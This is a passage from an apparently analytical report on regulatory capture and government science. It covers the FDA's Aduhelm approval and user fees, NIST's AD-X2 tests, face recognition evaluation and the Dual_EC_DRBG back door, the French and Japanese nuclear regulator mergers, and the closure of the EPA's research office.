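Neither count shows that anyone made a lenient decision in the hope of a job. Outside industry, a cancer specialist with experience of drug trials has few obvious employers except hospitals and universities. Companies might also pay more for a reviewer known for spotting weak evidence than for one who approved everything. To settle this, someone would have to compare the earlier decisions of reviewers who joined industry with those of colleagues who handled similar drugs and stayed. Prasad later ran the FDA's biologics centre and left in spring 2026.

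### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two nearly identical trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. More complete data later showed no benefit in one trial, but in the other, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale.

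FDA officials worked closely with Biogen to interpret the conflicting results and wrote a joint briefing document with the company for the agency's advisory committee. An FDA statistician thought the evidence too weak for approval. On 6 November 2020 the committee voted on whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

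The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the reduction in amyloid. Three committee members resigned, and Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year.

In December 2022 the staff of two House committees, then under Democratic control, published a report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, that called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, but could not establish the full number because the FDA's records were incomplete. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks' review. It also initially approved the drug for Alzheimer's patients in general,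 although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage.

The FDA defended the approval, and its internal review found the contacts with Biogen appropriate. Frequent contact is not suspicious by itself, because companies pay fees partly to consult the agency while developing a drug. The joint document is harder to defend, because the committee was supposed to judge Biogen's case independently and should have received the FDA's own view separately.

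The inquiry did not show that fees or hopes of an industry job had caused the approval. Patient groups had also campaigned for it, and the officials may have believed that clearing amyloid would help. Kwak's term "cultural capture" seems to describe the approval better than bribery or self-interest. The agency did not lack expertise, since its own statistician and outside advisers had both seen the problem. Medicare paid for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024.

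### The case for the fees

The strongest evidence for the fees is faster review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that in 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines were first approved abroad. It says the median review now takes 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, and about 70% of new medicines are first approved in the United States. A few very slow reviews can pull an average well above the median, so the comparison of review times probably overstates the gain, though the gain is still large.

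Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under PDUFA had gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken at most 56,000 years. So the fees could have saved more years of life than they took, even if Carpenter is right about the deadlines. But the estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, including many with serious risks.

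The biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) argues that fees pay for more reviewers and do not "change any safety standards". Fees do leave the legal standards unchanged, but the dispute over deadlines is about how officials apply them when time is short.

The money could also have come from taxes. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter and three co-authors found that reviews got faster as the FDA's staff grew, and that the source of the funding mattered little. This supports hiring more reviewers more than charging industry for them. But Congress has been slow to raise the FDA's tax funding, so without industry fees the agency might have been smaller.

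### Reviewers and researchers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the people who decide on applications. Carpenter and his colleagues studied approvals, Bien and Prasad traced reviewers, and the congressional inquiry examined officials' dealings with one company. None of them studied how fees affect the scientists who run experiments.

The FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research receives no industry fees, so it relies on Congress and the White House for its budget, and the drug companies' negotiators have no direct influence over it. Its funding fell from $78 million in 2025 to $72 million in 2026, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration wants to move its work to a new centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The move, which is unrelated to industry fees, would end the FDA's direct control of its main toxicology laboratory.

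Scientists who both review drugs and run experiments are more exposed to pressure from fees and deadlines. Staff in the FDA's product centres must record how they spend their time so that fees pay only for permitted work. Applications have deadlines and experiments usually don't, so a scientist with both to do will probably do the review first. Over several years, this could weaken the agency's research even if no company asked for that.

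The generic-drug programme carries a different risk, because manufacturers help choose the research questions. They don't decide the results, though, and the acyclovir study shows that a fee-funded method can produce findings unfavourable to a product. Fee funding doesn't protect the research budget either. In 2025 the FDA cut its fee-funded operating costs for generics, which include contracts, from $110 million to $84 million, although its accounts don't show how much of the cut came from research.

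## NIST: measurement by an agency that does not regulate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, is part of the Department of Commerce. It cannot ban a product or fine its maker. Its scientists review no applications, so they have none of the FDA's deadlines and earn no fees from approving products. The NRC, the FAA and the FDA all combine research with enforcement, so comparing them with NIST helps to separate the effects of research from those of enforcement.

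### Who uses NIST's measurements

NIST sells more than a thousand reference materials, from steel alloys to peanut butter. A food company can measure the fat in the peanut butter with its own instruments, and if the result differs from NIST's figure, it knows the instruments need attention.

NIST also develops test methods, and its staff sit on the committees that write voluntary standards. These standards become compulsory only when somebody with legal authority adopts them. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, requires manufacturers to test whether a smouldering cigarette will set a mattress alight, and it decides what counts as failing. Some brands burn hotter than others, so the commission's rule specifies a standard cigarette sold by NIST so that every laboratory uses the same ignition source.

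Courts use NIST's work less directly. Under FBI rules, crime laboratories must regularly check their DNA methods against a NIST reference sample, so a prosecutor can show that a laboratory gets the right result on a known sample. Defence lawyers can use a 2021 draft review in which NIST scientists concluded that there was not enough published data for outsiders to judge how reliably laboratories interpret samples containing several people's DNA.

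Computer security is the main exception to the voluntary use of NIST's standards. According to NIST, a 2002 law made it responsible for security standards for federal computer systems, except those used for national security, and required it to consult agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Many companies and foreign governments adopt these standards by choice. NIST also houses the US government's AI testing centre.

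### The battery additive AD-X2

In the 1940s Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder he claimed would extend the life of car batteries. It was mainly sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate, both cheap salts.

The claim was easy to believe because of how car batteries age. As a battery discharges, lead sulphate forms on its plates. If the battery stays discharged for long, the deposit hardens and the battery no longer takes a full charge. A long, slow recharge can undo some of this damage even without the powder. A customer who added the powder, recharged the battery slowly and found that it worked again would naturally credit the powder.

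The bureau's tests therefore needed untreated batteries for comparison. Its staff took used batteries, added AD-X2 to some, charged and discharged them all in the same way, and measured how much charge each could deliver. The treated batteries did no better than the untreated ones.

By early 1952 several federal agencies and a congressional committee had asked for new tests, and 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). Allen Astin, the acting director, agreed to test AD-X2 again and supervised the work himself in May. This time the bureau used a procedure that Ritchie, the seller, had said was sure to show the powder's merits. This was sensible because it left him little room to blame the method afterwards. The bureau again found no benefit.

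Ritchie kept campaigning. The Senate's small business committee had AD-X2 tested at MIT, and its consultant interpreted the results in Ritchie's favour. In January 1953 Sinclair Weeks became Secretary of Commerce under President Eisenhower, and in late March he forced Astin out. Weeks said the bureau had been "insufficiently objective", according to American Quarterly's *Beyond The Page*. The historian Joseph Martin writes in *Acid Test* that Weeks saw the finding as an attack on small business. Weeks also complained that the bureau had ignored the marketplace, where customers kept buying the powder, though satisfied customers are weak evidence for a remedy when the problem sometimes improves without it.

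History Today's *AD-X2* describes how staff arriving for work on 3 April found two dozen carnations at the gate with a card in memory of Astin. According to NIST's history, nearly 400 of them threatened to leave, which would have ended several programmes of military importance. Dozens of scientific organisations censured Weeks. The bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists and industrialists, demanded that Astin return. Weeks gave way, reinstating Astin temporarily at first and permanently in August.

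At Weeks's request, the National Academy of Sciences also reviewed the tests. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy's eleven-man committee called the tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit". By then Astin had his job back, so the protest probably helped him more than the review did. The bureau's military work also helped, and Weeks might have held out longer if the armed forces hadn't needed the laboratory.

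Despite the protest and the review, the Post Office, which polices mail fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, let Ritchie go on selling AD-X2. The director of a documentary about the affair told NIST that the story therefore had "no clear winners".

### Testing face recognition on photographs the developers never see

By 2019 NIST had been testing face recognition software for about two decades. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, and NIST runs them on its own collections of photographs and publishes the results.

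The software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. Whoever operates the system sets a threshold, and the software declares a match if the score reaches it. NIST measures two error rates at a given threshold T:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score T or higher.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that score below T.

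A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured how these errors varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The images were US police mugshots and photographs from visa applications, immigration benefit applications, and border crossings.

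False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the immigration application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

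Suppose the software, at some threshold, falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of Polish men and 1 in 1,000 pairs of Kenyan men. A search against 10,000 men from the same country would then return an average of 0.1 false matches for a Pole and 10 for a Kenyan. Grother and colleagues found that differences between groups in pairwise comparisons usually carried over to searches, although some developers' search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches.

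Many academic studies had missed how much false match rates differ between groups because they held the rate constant in each group and compared missed matches. This in effect gives each group its own threshold. A border gate normally has one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues compared the groups at a common threshold.

They did not try to explain the differences, but they noticed that several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Developers in China probably train their software on more East Asian faces, so more varied training data might reduce the gap.

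Keeping the photographs secret matters because a developer who had them could train the software on them, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how well it recognizes new faces. NIST ran the algorithms as it received them, without retraining. Developers can still submit new versions and learn something from each set of scores, but that is a very slow way to learn about millions of photographs.

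The photographs also came from systems that governments were using, so the results are more relevant to a border post than results from a laboratory collection would be. They are less relevant to surveillance video or internet pictures, which NIST did not test. Police searches often work differently, because detectives set the threshold to zero so that the software always returns, say, 50 candidates. The outcome then depends on the person who chooses among them.

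Different readers could quote different parts of the results. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stressed that the most accurate technologies showed "undetectable" differences between groups. That was true of some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, but most of the algorithms NIST tested did show differences. Grother and colleagues chose not to average across algorithms, because a buyer normally uses only one, and instead published more than 1,200 pages of charts on individual algorithms. This was the right decision scientifically, but it meant that each buyer had to look up the product.

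NIST had been giving developers figures on these differences since 2017, but Grother and colleagues thought developers still cared mainly about missing fewer true matches. The researchers planned to publish measures that would push developers towards equal false match rates. In 2022 NIST scientists published ways to summarise the differences in a single number for each algorithm.

In 2023 NIST split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation measures matching errors, including how they vary with age, sex and region of birth. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers other tasks, such as estimating someone's age or spotting a manipulated passport photograph. NIST adds results for new algorithms throughout the year. The best algorithms now make very few errors, but even when false match rates are tiny, one group's rate can be many times higher than another's.

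As Grother and colleagues pointed out, no official body in 2019 had specified how large a difference was tolerable in any use of face recognition. NIST could measure a hundredfold gap, but it could not keep the software out of an airport or require developers to submit software for testing. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, did not submit its software.

### A random number generator with a possible back door

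NIST had little reason to defer to the firms whose software it tested. In cryptography it worked with the NSA, which knew far more than NIST and had a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and intercepts other people's.

Encryption relies on secret keys, and computers make keys from random numbers. A computer normally collects a small amount of physical randomness and uses a fixed procedure, called a pseudorandom number generator, to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

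Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with its own rule for addition. A computer can easily add Q to itself s times, even when s is enormous, and get a new point, sQ. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from sQ to s. In simplified form, the generator works like this:

1. It starts with a secret number s.
2. It calculates sQ and releases most of the result as its output.
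3. It calculates sP and uses the result as its next secret number.

The weakness lies in the choice of P and Q. Someone could pick a private number d, choose Q, and set P = dQ. Then sP = d(sQ), so that person can multiply the output by d to get the generator's next secret number and predict everything it produces afterwards.

The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 7 and d be 3, so that P is 21. If s is 5, the output is 35 and the next secret is 105, which is 3 × 35. Here anyone can find d by dividing 21 by 7. Nobody knows how to do that division on the curve, so only the person who picked d can calculate the next secret from the output.

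On the smallest curve in the standard, the generator drops 16 of the 256 bits of each result before releasing it. An attacker who knows d can try all of the roughly 65,000 possible values for those bits and check each one against the next output. An ordinary computer can do this quickly.

Releasing so many bits also made the output slightly biased. The Norwegian researcher Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST about the bias in March 2006, before it published the standard. Discarding far more bits would have corrected the bias and closed the back door, since an attacker would have had to guess 120 bits, which have about 10³⁶ possible values. The NSA said the change was unnecessary and NIST accepted that, as the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review from NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

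### How the NSA's design became a NIST standard

The design entered NIST's standard through X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST and the NSA both took part in its work. Few outside cryptographers saw X9's drafts, and NIST based its own standard on X9's text.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs what happened from emails and drafts that NIST released. In an internal draft, John Kelsey, one of the standard's two authors at NIST, marked "the limit of my competence" on elliptic curves and asked for help from specialists, including "one of the NSA guys".

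In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson where Q came from. Johnson, a private-sector cryptographer who had presented the design at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public counterpart of some random private key, which is the dangerous case. He added that the NSA had vetoed a safer way of generating Q and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

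By 2005 members of X9 knew that a back door was possible, and two Certicom employees had described it in a patent application. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST compromised by adding a method for users to generate their own constants. But the standard discouraged them from using it, and products needed the NSA's constants to get certified, as *Dual EC DRBG* (2014) points out. NIST later told the outside reviewers that it knew of no requests to validate other constants.

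The United States also got the Dual_EC_DRBG generator into an international standard. In 2003 its delegation objected to an entire draft that 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved, and offered a 153-page replacement that included the generator. The International Organization for Standardization published a version with the generator in 2005.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a conference in August 2007. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, advised people not to use the generator, but he was puzzled that the NSA would want such an obvious back door. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

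Most cryptographers then forgot about Dual_EC_DRBG, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. But RSA Security had made it the default in a software library that other firms built into their products, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. More than 50 NIST-validated software and hardware modules included the generator, although many of their users may never have switched it on.

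In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA ran a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG within days and withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

### What the 2014 reviewers found

The committee that once demanded Astin's return still advises NIST and is now called the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. It asked seven outside experts to examine how NIST sets cryptographic standards, and each wrote a separate report.

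Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had built in a back door. He believed NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively to NSA". NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff at the time, and the people working on the standard had too many other projects. In his account, a NIST employee admitted that the agency had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one.

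Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, wrote that NIST had only a handful of cryptographers and suggested a team of about 40. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel called NIST negligent but said he could not tell whether it had been complicit. He had not reviewed its internal documents, and the NSA was still deciding which of its exchanges with NIST the reviewers could see. The review therefore gives strong evidence that NIST lacked expertise, and much weaker evidence about whether anyone pressured its staff.

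NIST could not simply have ignored the NSA, whose advice was sometimes excellent. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor consulted the NSA on the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA's changes to one part of the design strengthened it against a method of attack that academic researchers discovered only years later. The NSA also pushed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key first proposed, which made trying every key 256 times easier. An agency without its own experts would have had trouble telling the helpful change from the harmful one.

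This resembles the problem Kwak describes, in which an agency acts in good faith but cannot check what it is told. It isn't regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the NSA is not a regulated industry. The reviewers mainly called for more staff and more open procedures. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", and that it ask for changes to the consultation requirement where the requirement got in the way.

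Open competitions can make up for some missing expertise. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced the Data Encryption Standard, by inviting proposals from around the world and letting competitors try to break one another's designs. Preneel and others praised the result. Competitions take years, though, and Preneel thought NIST was already publishing more documents than outside cryptographers had time to check.

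NIST finished revising its procedures in March 2016. It used another competition to choose encryption that should resist quantum computers, and published the first of the new standards in 2024. The revised procedures did not reassure Daniel Bernstein, who had helped expose the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2022 he sued NIST to obtain records of the NSA's part in that competition.

### Budget and staff in 2025 and 2026

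Congress provides most of NIST's money. It gave the agency a little under $1.2 billion for fiscal 2025, not counting the much larger semiconductor subsidies that NIST helps manage. The Trump administration proposed cutting about $325 million for 2026, more than a quarter, but Congress did not accept that cut in the spending law it passed in January 2026.

NIST had roughly 3,400 employees before 2025 and lost several hundred that year through dismissals, buyouts and early retirements. Buyouts are a poor way to shrink a laboratory because managers can't choose who leaves. Felten wrote in 2014 that, as he understood it, NIST had hired one expert on elliptic curves. In specialities with so few experts, a single retirement could leave the agency as dependent on outsiders as it was in 2005.

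### Whether distance from enforcement helps

The usual argument for keeping NIST out of enforcement is that firms cooperate more readily with a laboratory that can't punish them. Its face recognition tests support this, since developers submitted prototypes that were not necessarily on sale and let NIST publish the results. Boeing, by contrast, kept simulator data on MCAS from the FAA because no law required it to share the data.

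But developers also had a commercial reason to take part, because a good NIST score helps them sell software to governments. Many would probably have entered the same tests if a regulator had run them. Voluntary testing also lets a firm with a weak product stay away, whereas a regulator could require every firm to be tested.

Scientists' trust in NIST seems to have depended more on its conduct than on its lack of legal powers. The agency had no enforcement powers in 1953, when it gained their trust by standing by a sound test under political pressure. It still had none in 2013, when it lost much of that trust because it had vouched for a design it could not check.

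The bureau's lack of enforcement power didn't keep politics out of its battery work either. The Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission could act on its tests, which gave Ritchie a reason to attack the laboratory. A seller has much less reason to fight a finding that nobody will use. If that is right, NIST may have industry's goodwill partly because its findings rarely hurt a company.

NIST's work can have consequences even though the agency cannot enforce it. Its standard cigarette matters because a safety regulator wrote it into a rule, and Dual_EC_DRBG spread partly because federal purchasers wanted certified products. Other authorities have begun to act on the kind of problem that NIST measured in face recognition. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, partly because the company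 had not tested the technology's accuracy.

NIST's findings have consequences when an agency with legal power takes them up, but no law generally requires an agency to do that. Congress could change this without making NIST a regulator. It already requires the Department of Transportation to respond within 90 days to recommendations from the NTSB, which also investigates without making rules. Under a similar duty in 1953, the Post Office could still have let Ritchie go on selling AD-X2, but it would have had to explain why.

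## France, Japan and the US Environmental Protection Agency: research bodies merged or closed

France long kept its nuclear safety experts apart from the officials who used their advice, much as the United States keeps NIST apart from enforcement. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and assessed reactors, and the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) made the decisions, until the two merged on 1 January 2025. Japan had merged its own support body into its nuclear regulator in 2014, after the Fukushima accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead broke up its research office in 2025 and 2026.

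### How France separated assessment from decision

In the 1990s most French reactor safety experts worked in an institute attached to the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), which also developed reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission once had the same conflict of interest. In 1998 the prime minister asked Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who chaired parliament's science and technology office (OPECST), to propose a better arrangement, according to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale (2023). The reform produced the safety research institute IRSN, and a 2006 law made the regulator, ASN, independent of ministers.

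IRSN was a technical support organisation, which means that it did safety assessments and research for a regulator. Its research included experiments in the CEA's Cabri reactor, which show how fuel rods behave in a sudden surge of power. A typical licensing question went through these steps:

1. EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's reactors, asked to change something, such as how long a reactor could operate.
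2. ASN asked IRSN for an opinion.
3. IRSN's engineers questioned EDF, repeated some calculations with their own computer codes, and sent ASN an opinion with recommendations.
4. On the biggest questions, ASN also consulted a committee of outside experts, who heard from both IRSN and EDF.
5. ASN decided, and it was free to reject IRSN's advice.

A 2015 law required IRSN to publish the opinions that public authorities requested from it, and many appeared before ASN had made its decision. Anyone could then compare the advice with the decision, and ASN had to expect questions if it dropped a recommendation. IRSN also had its own director and budget, so an ASN official who disliked a draft could not simply order a rewrite.

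ASN had about 500 staff and IRSN about 1,600, so ASN could not always check the advice it relied on from IRSN. IRSN did not have to answer for the consequences of being too cautious.

### The French merger

In February 2023 the government announced that it would break up IRSN, moving its assessors to ASN and most of its researchers to the CEA. Staff went on strike, and the National Assembly rejected the plan in March. That July, *Les conséquences d’une éventuelle réorganisation de l’ASN et de l’IRSN* (Fugit and Piednoir, 2023), a report for OPECST, recommended a single independent authority that would keep research and assessment together. The government adopted this version, and the Assembly passed it in March 2024 by 260 votes to 259.

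The government's main argument for the merger was workload. France wants to build at least six large reactors and keep its old ones running for longer, and several companies are proposing small ones. A single body, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), would not have to pass questions back and forth or compete with itself for scarce specialists. The title of the law of 21 May 2024, cited in ASNR's annual report (ASNR, 2026), gives the reform's purpose as meeting the challenge of the nuclear industry's revival.

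The safety law stated that purpose in its title, which made people suspicious. The CGT trade union argued in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. Other opponents feared that researchers would lose time to urgent licensing work and that the public would no longer see disagreements between the experts and the authority.

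France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, started up in 2024, twelve years late, largely because of faulty welds and other construction problems. Faster safety assessments, which the merger was meant to bring, would not have saved many of those years. The government's case for the merger is stronger for the future, when there may be many more applications.

To meet some of the objections, the law requires ASNR to keep the people responsible for an assessment distinct from those responsible for the decision, but it leaves much of the detail to the authority's internal rules, and both groups now answer to the same board. The law also gave the CEA the IRSN service that supplies radiation badges to workers, according to another hearing record of the Assemblée nationale, and moved IRSN's defence experts to the defence ministry.

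The available evaluations come mostly from ASNR itself. Its board wrote on 1 March 2026 that the authority was "pleinement opérationnelle" (fully operational), but that is little evidence of whether its experts still speak freely. At the time, ASNR had not yet set up the scientific council that will advise on its research programmes. OPECST is legally required to follow the reform, and ASNR reports to it on the merger. OPECST is well informed but not detached, because it designed the earlier system and recommended the merger that replaced it.

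The merger still has critics. The Gazette Nucléaire's *Des acteurs du programme nucléaire pour évaluer le soutien aux ENR électriques* calls it a forced march and objects that ASNR's president used to run the national radioactive waste agency. That agency wants to build a deep repository in eastern France, and ASNR must assess its safety.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA's officials were mostly generalists who changed jobs every few years. The agency relied on a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for safety analysis, research and some inspections.

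On paper this looked a little like the French system, but JNES had no comparable public voice and also relied on industry. In late 2011 Japanese newspapers reported that it had based some inspection documents on drafts written by the firms it was inspecting.

Parliament set up an independent commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* links this capture to the regulators' lack of expertise. Regulators knew less than the utilities, so they deferred to them, put off new rules and let companies apply existing ones voluntarily. For example, regulators knew that plants needed reinforcing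 to meet new guidelines but said that "action should be taken autonomously by the operator", in a passage quoted by Scientific American.

In that example, NISA already knew of the danger, so more research would not have helped. The commission found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA had also learned from the NRC about emergency measures that American plants adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

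Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* distinguishes three kinds of regulatory failure: too few resources, poor management and expertise, and capture. It finds no sign that NISA was short of money. GEPR (2012), a Japanese energy policy site, accepts that capture occurred but criticizes the commission's evidence for it. GEPR points out that the commission's report calls NISA a captive in a passage about radiation protection standards, which the utilities had lobbied to influence. That passage has little to do with tsunamis. Still, few of the American cases have such direct evidence of industry intent.

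The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It is an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, and its founding law restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The law also called for JNES to merge into the NRA so that specialists would work inside the regulator. The merger took effect on 1 March 2014 and brought in roughly 400 people. The NRA set up a training centre and a department for standards and research.

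In January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of regulators from other countries to Japan for a peer review. They praised the independence and openness of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). But nearly two years after the merger, the team still told the NRA to recruit and train more competent staff, and told the government to change the law to make inspections more effective. A follow-up team in 2020 found that Japan had dealt with most of the recommendations.

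These reviews covered the whole regulator, so they can't separate the effect of absorbing JNES from the effects of new laws and a new commission. They are also fairly lenient. A similar team gave NISA a broadly favourable review in 2007, less than four years before the accident. Better evidence came in November 2024, when the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. It was the first such refusal under the rules adopted after Fukushima. NISA would probably have found it harder to refuse, but the NRA's legal independence may explain that difference just as well as its expertise does.

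### What the EPA's research office supplied

The EPA had an Office of Research and Development from 1970. The office monitored pollutants, assessed how toxic they were and tested ways to clean them up. It had about 1,540 positions in 2025, according to PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*, and ten facilities around the country. It was separate from the programme offices, which write the rules on air, water, chemicals and waste. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025) says that it generally chose its own projects.

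The office influenced regulation most directly through the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which estimated how much of a chemical a person can safely take in. Suppose rats show no harm from a chemical at 1 milligram a day per kilogram of body weight. Assessors might divide by 10 because people could be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. That leaves 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.8 milligrams a day for an adult weighing 80 kilograms. If the water office assumes that a fifth of a person's exposure comes from drinking water, water can contribute 0.16 milligrams a day. For someone who drinks 2.5 litres a day, the safe concentration is then 0.064 milligrams per litre.

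The legal limit starts from this figure but can be looser, because it also depends on what water companies can achieve. Dividing by 3 instead of 10 at either step would more than triple the figure, so manufacturers have an interest in who chooses the divisor. State governments and other federal agencies also used IRIS figures, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026).

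The research office also wrote the scientific reviews behind the national limits on ozone, soot and other common air pollutants. Its scientists ran a laboratory in North Carolina where volunteers breathed controlled amounts of polluted air. Others developed a way to search water for fluorinated chemicals and used it to find one, GenX, in the Cape Fear River.

### The case for closing it, and against

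On 18 July 2025 the EPA announced staff cuts in the office as part of a restructuring that it said would save $748.8 million (EPA 2025). That figure covers the whole restructuring and exceeds the $501.4 million that the agency's research programmes had in 2025. The EPA said that moving scientists into the programme offices would tie their work more closely to the agency's rules.

The second reason is a serious one. The House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026) notes that several reviews by Congress's auditors and the National Academy of Sciences raised concerns about the EPA's research, including the research office's isolation from the rest of the agency. Similar isolation probably explains why the FAA's studies of pilots' reaction times had so little effect on the 737 MAX.

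For 2026 the House Appropriations Committee backed the administration's proposal to cut the research programmes by 40%, while the Senate committee proposed a 2% cut and wanted the reorganisation stopped. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) had told the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, that the office was "enshrined in statute", but the law is less clear. A 1980 act requires a separately identified programme of long-term research, with 15% of research funding set aside for it, but doesn't necessarily require a separate office to run it.

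The critics' strongest objection is about political control. The successor, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, opened on 19 October 2025 inside the Administrator's own office (Willson, Bogardus and Borst, 2025, *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office*). A March 2026 memo requires its work to fit the administration's priorities. Work to meet the needs of other offices and agencies must have the support of "appropriate political leadership", so that there are "no surprises". Chris Frey, who ran the old office under President Biden, said that the new office's scientists will not be able to release findings that political leaders dislike (Bogardus and Borst, 2026, *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers*).

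The EPA's *FACT CHECK* (2026) correctly replies that a political appointee also led the old office, but having an appointee in charge is different from having a rule that makes political support a condition of the work. Maureen Gwinn, who wrote the memo, told a House hearing in June 2026 that it was partly meant to ensure the research supported the administration. She also said that some projects touching on executive orders had been delayed, according to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026).

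Moving scientists into programme offices does not protect them either. In September 2025 political appointees reportedly told scientists in the water office to stop work on papers headed for publication, pending a new review, according to Engadget's *EPA scientists were reportedly ordered to halt publication of research papers*. The problem predates this administration's second term. In 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General upheld some of the complaints of five agency scientists who said that officials had retaliated against them for differing scientific opinions. The five had worked on new chemicals in a programme office, where companies are usually waiting for the agency's decision.

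Whether industry was behind the closure is disputed. Friedman (2026) reported in *How the Trump Administration Ended Independent Science at the E.P.A* that the office was a target because its findings had often led to tighter and more expensive rules. The EPA says the reorganisation had nothing to do with industry. The public evidence shows political control of the research much more clearly than capture by any firm.

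### Staff and research in late 2026

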